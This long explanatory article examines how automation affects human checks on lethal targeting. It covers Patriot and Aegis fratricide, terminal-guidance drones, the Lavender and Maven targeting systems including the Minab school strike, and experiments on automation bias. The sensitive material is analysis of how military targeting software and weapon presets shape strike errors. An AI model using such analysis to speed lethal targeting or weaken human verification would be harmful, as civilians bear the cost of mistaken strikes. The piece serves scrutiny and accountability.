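Commanders changed the arrangements again, barring crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Air Force also withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so this took Patriot out of the fight, Hawley says. Luckily, no more missiles came. Within about two weeks, the result of doing nothing had changed from a possible launch to almost certainly no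 launch.

### Why so many friendly aircraft were at risk

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alerts would have been wrong.

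IFF was supposed to remove most of this risk. A missing reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if friendly transponders nearly always answer. Silence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by up to 100 if friendly transponders fail one time in 100, but by at most five if they fail one time in five. The Defense Science Board reported that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly" and that earlier exercises had shown the same problem. A crew that did not know this would have treated silence as much stronger evidence than it was.

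The board also criticised the largely automatic operating protocol, which it thought suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

Of 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, two hit friendly aircraft. Training was a large part of the problem. In a briefing, the Army blamed 12 years of focus on ballistic missiles for the decline in operators' ability to track all the aircraft around them (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised its "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. He adds that earlier tests had revealed the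 classification errors, but operators were never taught about them.

Hawley warns against blaming the crews for trusting the machine too much, since they did what the Army had taught and rewarded. *Machine Failing* (2024) also points to earlier flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong and teaches operators to question its classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

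### The Gettysburg, December 2024

The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of an American carrier group in the Red Sea. On December 22, 2024, hours after the group's first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, the ship fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of one jet ejected just before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

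The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the faults that the Navy's investigators found. The ship's data link with other units had failed repeatedly, its IFF worked only intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was down. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that some aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

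The captain decided to fire, so the weapon did not act simply because nobody objected. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose reports that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's grasp of events.

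Once somebody has approved a shot, doing nothing lets it continue, much as in veto mode. After the launch, a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us," and a lawyer on the group's staff noticed signs of friendly aircraft where the supposed missile was. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes, Air Force Times writes. Only a very quick order could have prevented the second missile, which left within about a minute of the first. But the ship was also tracking a third friendly aircraft, though it did not fire at that one.

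U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts more weight on people than on equipment. It cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. But TWZ quotes a Navy officer who said the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident, and it relieved the captain of command.

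### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The 2026 war with Iran has produced at least one confirmed case of friendly fire in air defence. On the morning of March 2, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait, according to US Central Command. All six crew members ejected and survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service figures also list the three jets as losses to friendly fire.

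Early speculation centred on a ground-based missile battery. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), the Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, one at each jet. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that the Journal relied on three people familiar with the early findings and that Reuters could not confirm their account.

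Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace, and one had killed six American soldiers at a port. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert, and radar operators classified the approaching F-15Es as a threat. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reports that investigators were checking whether the jets' identification equipment worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes, and whether the two sides could communicate.

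If the pilot did fire, no preset explains the mistake, because a person launched each of the three missiles at friendly aircraft. Approval mode protects against a machine's error when the operator can notice the error independently. A pilot sent after three "hostile" aircraft in crowded airspace on the basis of ground radar may not be able to do that.

### Terminal guidance and jamming in Ukraine

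In Ukraine, jamming often prevents drone operators from acting at all. An operator flying a small attack drone by video link may lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, where a jammer near the target is strongest. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The operator flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen, then software follows the marked image and steers the drone into it.

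In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimates that drones with such guidance succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent without it. These rates do not show how often the software drifted onto a different object, which matters most for people near the target. In July 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

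A preset determines what a drone does when it loses its link to the operator. Without terminal guidance, the drone will probably miss or crash, which usually ends the attack. If it has already locked onto a target, it continues the attack. As in veto mode, the attack goes ahead by default, but here the operator has no way to veto it.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, the distance that Mother Jones gives for this kind of guidance. In that time a family could step out of the vehicle, or the operator could recognise it as an ambulance. The operator may be able to break the lock and steer the drone away, but only while the link works. AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" for this purpose.

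Engineers could instead program a drone to abandon its attack when it loses contact, but then an enemy could defeat it with a jammer, which is the problem terminal guidance was meant to solve. Fibre-optic drones, which both Russia and Ukraine use, let the operator abort an attack despite jamming. They trail a thin cable that radio jamming cannot affect, so the operator can watch and steer until impact unless the cable breaks. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range.

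With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the Russian V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. Its operator may choose little more than the area, and if the link is lost, the operator cannot correct the drone's choice of target or its aim.

### Attacks too fast for approval

The best argument for veto mode is that some attacks come faster than people can approve shots. Suppose 20 missiles flying at 300 metres per second appear over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship. They will arrive in about 83 seconds. An operator who spends ten seconds on each can approve eight interceptions, and the other 12 missiles get through unless another defence stops them. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that defending against such saturation attacks requires a high level of automation. He also warns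 that operators who trust the machine too little can prevent it from acting when it should.

Veto mode does not give this operator any more time. They can still examine only eight tracks, and the ship fires at the other 12 without anyone having looked at them properly. That is the right result if all 12 are missiles, but if one is a fighter returning to its carrier, the ship fires at it with only nominal supervision from the crew.

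Hawley thinks this is how supervision usually works in practice. He writes that officials say a system is under "positive human control" even when this means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". People are poor at watching a screen for hours while nothing happens and then intervening correctly within seconds. The Army general who asked for Hawley's study of the 2003 shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its setting.

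One compromise is to use veto mode only for the fastest threats and require approval for everything else. This is sensible but depends on the machine classifying the threat correctly. The Patriots that destroyed the F/A-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, and a false track was enough to make them fire. Crews can reduce the danger by also limiting veto mode to a direction that friendly aircraft avoid and to the duration of a raid. Somebody has to remember to switch veto mode off afterward, and everyone who can give orders to the launchers has to know when it is on.

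## Targeting software and the time left to check a target

Incoming missiles are so fast that a ship's crew has only seconds to approve a shot. People who plan air strikes usually have longer, and many of their targets are buildings, which don't move. How long they spend on each target depends largely on how many targets their software produces and how much checking their commanders demand.

### From data feed to approval queue

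Armies keep most details of their targeting programs secret, but the general design is well known. A program takes in data such as drone video, satellite images, phone records and old intelligence files. It finds objects by comparing shapes in new images with shapes that people have labelled "tank" or "launcher". It can find people by starting from a list of known fighters and searching for others who resemble them, for instance in whom they call or how often they change phones.

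The program scores each match and nominates every one that scores above a cut-off. Operators don't see matches below the cut-off unless they look for them. The program then ranks the nominations in a queue, and an operator accepts or rejects them.

According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the main American system, Maven, uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by strategic importance. This is a sensible way to decide what to hit first, but it can mislead a hurried operator because a high rank doesn't mean that the target's identity is certain. For example, a building suspected of being a headquarters on the basis of one old report can rank above a tank in plain view.

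### Who sets the cut-off

In an invented example, a program scores a million adults, 30,000 of whom are fighters. With a strict cut-off, it flags half the fighters and one in 1,000 civilians. The list then has 15,000 fighters and 970 civilians, so 94 percent of the people listed are fighters.

Headquarters wants more targets, so somebody lowers the cut-off until the program flags 80 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians. The list grows to 24,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, which means only 71 percent of the people on it are fighters. The program can still tell fighters from civilians about as well as before, but nearly half of the added names belong to civilians.

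Operators see the same label on the added names as on the old ones. If somebody tested the list at the strict cut-off and told them it was 94 percent accurate, that figure is now badly wrong, and they can't tell from their screens.

Whoever picks the cut-off, perhaps an engineer, an intelligence unit or a commander, therefore sets much of the operator's decision threshold in advance. People also decide beforehand who counts as a "fighter" in the training examples, which databases the program reads, and whether the screen shows how old the evidence is. An operator can reject a nomination but usually cannot undo these choices.

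### Seconds per target

In another illustrative example, 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day without a break have 864,000 seconds between them to check targets. If one reviewer checks each target, 1,000 targets a day leave 864 seconds for each, or a little over 14 minutes. At 5,000 targets a day, each gets 173 seconds. If two reviewers must separately check each of those 5,000 targets, each check can last 86 seconds.

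Now suppose that 10 percent of nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. Then 50 errors get through out of 1,000 nominations, and 250 out of 5,000. This comparison favors the software, because it assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors in three minutes as in 14.

Hiring 80 more reviewers would restore the 14 minutes but would still leave 250 errors if reviewers kept catching half of the wrong nominations. To get back to 50 errors, reviewers would have to catch 90 percent of the wrong nominations, or the software would have to be wrong only 2 percent of the time.

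More time also helps only if the reviewer has something new to look at. A reviewer may notice a playground within a minute of opening a recent satellite image, but rereading an old file for 14 minutes probably won't reveal that it is out of date.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known testimony about short checks comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes several digital tools that the Israeli army used there. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and the Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack.

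The Gospel became widely known through *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the system could generate targets almost automatically, far faster than people had before. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new targeting unit had produced 100 in a day.

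A second investigation, by +972 Magazine (2024), quotes six intelligence officers on Lavender. They said that the system, at its peak, had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

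The armed groups have hardly any women in their ranks, so a woman's name or voice was a sign of a mistake. But checking a target's sex cannot catch a man whom the system has wrongly marked, such as a civilian with the same name as a fighter. The officers said the wrongly marked people included police officers, civil-defence workers and relatives of militants. Many of them would have been men, so the check would have missed them.

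Sources quoted by Ynetnews said that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90 percent of them correct, after which the army approved extensive use of the system. If that rate had held for all 37,000 names on Lavender's list, about 3,700 of them would have been wrong. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, likewise writes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. These figures are not estimates of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list, and strikes on houses also killed relatives and neighbours who were not on it.

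The 90 percent figure probably did not hold throughout the war. One of the officers, whom +972 calls B., said the number of names changed all the time because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system began to list police officers and civil-defence workers. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for those longer lists.

The army rejects this account. It told reporters that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). The Guardian published the full statement in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the statement's central claim, that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The army also said that its analysts must examine each target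 independently.

The denial is hard to reconcile with a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described a tool that started from known militants, ranked other people by how closely they resembled those militants, and applied a threshold. He also insisted that people made the decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test either side's claims unless the army opens its systems.

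### Haste, or a rule that allowed it

In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues say the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted, that is, the army's own rules of engagement.

They cite a December 2024 Washington Post report that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one when the war began. The New York Times reported in the same month that an order of October 7, 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, many more than in Israel's earlier wars. +972's sources had also said that a senior officer relaxed the limits on harming civilians. Fortune (2024) contrasts the use of Lavender with the much stricter vetting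 the army used to apply before marking a person for killing.

The testimony about the 20 seconds partly supports this reading. The same officer said he handled dozens of targets a day. Even 100 targets at 20 seconds each take only 33 minutes, so a short shift alone cannot explain his speed. He more likely stopped after 20 seconds because nobody required more. Under the threshold formula, a commander who lets officers act on a 90 percent label without another check treats a wrong strike as at most nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, even before counting the fighter's family.

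But Kahn and colleagues go too far in presenting this as a correction of the testimony, because both accounts can be true. If commanders decide that 90 percent is good enough, an officer has little reason to spend more than 20 seconds checking a target. Some of the testimony also describes haste directly. One source told +972 that the army sometimes struck based on a rough phone location, often to save time, when a little more work would have given a better one.

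The disagreement affects how to prevent such errors. Giving the officer ten minutes per name would have changed little if the army still required him only to confirm that the target was a man. It would also have had to tell him what else to check, or raise the cut-off.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, counts more than 150 data inputs. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson puts the number at more than 179 in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Maven can also recommend weapons and, according to Military Times, draft a legal justification for each strike.

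Targeting software saves a lot of labour. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 soldiers using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

According to Manson, Maven had the capacity to process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare as US strikes targets* cites a Pentagon figure of more than 2,000 in the first four days, an average of about 500 a day. The military has not published how many nominations its staff reviewed or how many reviewers it had, so reviewers may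 have had far more or far less time to check a target than the 173 seconds calculated above.

Manson also spoke to an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little information about why the system had flagged them. This is one soldier's account, and it does not show that any of the targets were wrong. But an operator who accepts by habit turns approval mode into something close to veto mode, because a target goes forward unless something about it stands out.

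It is hard to say how often Maven is wrong. Military Times cites Defense Department data according to which the system correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time. Bloomberg had already reported that figure in early 2024, along with 84 percent for soldiers identifying tanks, and later versions of Maven may well do better. The 60 percent figure also combines two kinds of error, tanks that the software misses and lorries that it calls tanks, so it cannot replace the hypothetical 10 percent in the arithmetic above.

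American officials answer such worries by pointing to the person who approves the strike. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, has also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

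These statements may all be true, but they concern who authorises a strike, not what that person has checked. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon the more useful question of whether a human had verified one particular target, a school in the town of Minab.

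### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website.

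The Pentagon has investigated the strike, but outsiders know the findings mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day.

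The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm offices, which Hegseth had cut heavily, looked at the site.

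The officials also said some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Staff who believed the program checked the age of its data would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was current. This is a form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the system doesn't flag it.

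Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 175. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) gives a reported 175 dead, including 120 children. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, has cited at least 156. According to Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, he included 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who were trying to fetch their children, a school-bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media for at least 168 children, but that appears to be the total others give for all the dead.

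In a non-binding report in September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack, along with another in Lamerd the same day. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

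The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said in September that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections were on November 3, and by early December the report still did not appear to be public.

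### What part the software played

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven processed the site and included it among its recommended targets. In the spring, outsiders did not know whether AI had played any role. Nothing published so far indicates that a program chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

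The public still does not know whether a language model helped to rank the site, how long anyone looked at it, whether anyone opened a recent image, or whether Maven displayed the date of the underlying record.

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because they had compiled the stale data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, also thinks the missiles flew to the coordinates they were given. A similar error occurred in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Officers had used a poor method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

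This defence works against the claim that an AI mistook a school for a naval base, but less well against the complaint that the software helped staff prepare a long target list so quickly that nobody caught an old mistake. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. The answer depends partly on whether staff could see anything besides the old database entry.

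The legal presumption that a school is civilian would not have helped either, because staff who saw only the words "Revolutionary Guard facility" had no reason to doubt that the target was military.

The shortage of time came from the number of targets and from a start date that the American government had helped to choose, not from the target itself. The school was a fixed site that had been visible from space for about nine years, and an analyst could have compared the entry with a new image at any time since 2017. A former defence official quoted by Singh thought that the site might have been on target lists for years and said that somebody should have flagged it before the strike.

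### Can software leave more time for checking?

Supporters argue that the systems should make such mistakes rarer. A program can compare thousands of old entries with new images overnight, and when it takes over the copying and sorting, analysts can spend those hours on doubtful cases.

People with plenty of time also make terrible mistakes. In August 2021, an American drone crew and its analysts followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours and mistook an aid worker for a bomber. The resulting strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. No military has published its targeting error rates from before and after it adopted AI, so nobody can show that targeting was safer per strike without it.

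The time software saves can go into checking each target only if commanders keep the list short when the software could make it longer. If the 20 reviewers in the example had only 200 targets a day, they could spend 72 minutes on each. In both wars, however, commanders used the software to attack more targets. Intelligence officers in Gaza described constant pressure to supply more of them, and RUSI concluded that Israel's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut hours of work to minutes, but the officials said the staff still had too little time.

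More accurate software can still lead to more mistaken strikes if it nominates enough additional targets. Suppose that software halves the share of wrong nominations from 10 to 5 percent, while the number of nominations rises from 1,000 to 5,000 a day. If reviewers still catch half of the wrong nominations, the number they miss rises from 50 to 125 a day. A military might accept this if each strike mattered enough to the outcome of the war, but it could not say that the software had reduced the number of mistaken strikes.

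The best evidence for the defence is what Palantir did after Minab. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company built functions into Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything inconsistent or disqualifying that human reviewers may have missed. The person said these functions have already caught some anomalies. A tool like this might have flagged the walls and the football pitch, or found the analyst's 2019 remarks if somebody had connected it to the system that stored them. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many bad targets the new functions miss, or what an operator must do when one flags a problem.

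## Experiments on when people follow or reject machine advice

A warning that a target's file is out of date can prevent a mistaken strike only if the operator heeds it. Operators may dismiss a correct warning, or take the absence of a warning as proof that the file is sound. Psychologists have studied both mistakes since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation, and a few researchers have run similar experiments with soldiers.

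### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a farm truck because the software labelled it a launcher. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Staff would have made this error if they had relied on Maven to flag the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

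In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants used a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term in 2015. They found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often refused to rely on it, even if it had outperformed a human forecaster.

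Reducing one of these problems can make the other worse. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An operator who accepts all of them makes ten errors of commission and never rejects right advice. If a commander tells the operator to be more sceptical, and the operator rejects half of the recommendations at random, the errors of commission fall to five on average, but the operator also rejects about 45 right recommendations. To reduce both problems, the operator must be able to tell good advice from bad. An operator who learns that the software mislabels farm trucks at dusk can reject those labels and keep the rest. But learning this would not correct a habit of ignoring the software's correct labels at noon.

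Governments have worried more about automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point to a political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, which urges states to train personnel to understand these systems and be less prone to automation bias. Training that taught only distrust could reduce this bias by making operators ignore good advice.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft-identification task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide, and they could not see all of the aircraft clearly. The last five rounds were harder.

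After most answers, the cadet got advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the teammate as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and they chose at random whether the advice was right. The cadets then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In the remaining rounds, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

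The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All of them had attended university and were 25 or younger. Before the experiment, the researchers thought that officers who expect fast-moving battles might rely on a machine more than civilians do, or that their training might teach them to use it with care.

To measure mistakes, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), while members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

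These percentages include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, the rates should roughly double when only rounds with wrong advice are counted. The researchers ran a regression on those 870 rounds, adjusting for participants' practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and views of it. The estimated rate of following wrong advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

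Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups, and they conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. This conclusion is doubtful. If half of the rounds contained correct advice, the reported aversion would cover about 90 percent of those rounds. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these rounds their first answer was probably right and the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues apparently counted everyone who kept their answer after correct advice as averse to the algorithm, including people who had no reason to change it.

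The published counts do not show how often the cadets or the public rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the claim that both groups were equally averse to correct advice is unproven.

### Better calibrated, or better at the task?

The researchers think the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, meaning it matched the AI's reliability more closely. The cadets may also simply have been better at recognising aircraft. The public identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, which is hardly better than chance, and someone so close to guessing has good reason to take advice.

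Let a be the probability that a person's own answer is right and b the probability that the adviser is right. Assume that their mistakes are independent and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When the two disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or enemy, the probability that the adviser is right is:

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

This is above one half whenever b is greater than a, so a person should follow the adviser if it is right more often than they are.

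Suppose participants believed that a well-tested AI was right 85 percent of the time and an AI still in training 60 percent of the time. When a member of the public with that group's average practice score disagreed with one of these AIs, the well-tested one would be right 84 percent of the time and the one in training 58 percent, so that person should follow either one. For a cadet with the average score among cadets, the figures would be 63 and 31 percent, so the cadet should follow only the well-tested AI.

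The participants' behaviour partly fits this. With AI and human advisers combined, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in training. The public changed theirs about equally often in both conditions (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' sensitivity to testing as a sign of calibration, but people who know they are bad at a task can sensibly treat well-tested and in-training advisers alike.

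The gap remained in the regression after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which gives some support to their view, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. The cadets' opinions also suggest that they were more cautious about AI than the public. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. But the cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits.

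The comparison has other weaknesses. Many people started using chatbots between the 2022 survey and the 2025 one. The researchers reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. The cadets all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The course director invited 529 cadets, and fewer than half took part, for a tiny amount of extra course credit. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, and no lives depended on the cadets' answers. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the difference.

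### Nine countries, and a little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which covered about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. This pattern would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

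One study combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The estimated rate was 25 percent for people in the middle and 16 percent for those at the top.

The curve shows who relied on the AI but not who relied on it too much, because it counts a switch from a wrong answer to a right one the same as a switch from right to wrong. Knowledge of AI also accounts for very little of the difference between people. Even with all the other variables included, the researchers' models explain at most about 2 percent of the variation in switching. A commander would therefore learn little from an AI quiz about which operators will defer to the machine.

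More encouragingly, among people who did badly in practice, those with more background in AI were more likely to correct a wrong first answer when the algorithm suggested the right one. Their accuracy rose from around 50 percent at the bottom of the index of AI background to nearly 70 percent at the top.

### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference. They ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. Before starting, participants saw a reminder that mistakes could cause children to suffer and die.

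In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial images in succession, for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 percent for first answers to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Participants changed their decisions about firing roughly as often as their identifications.

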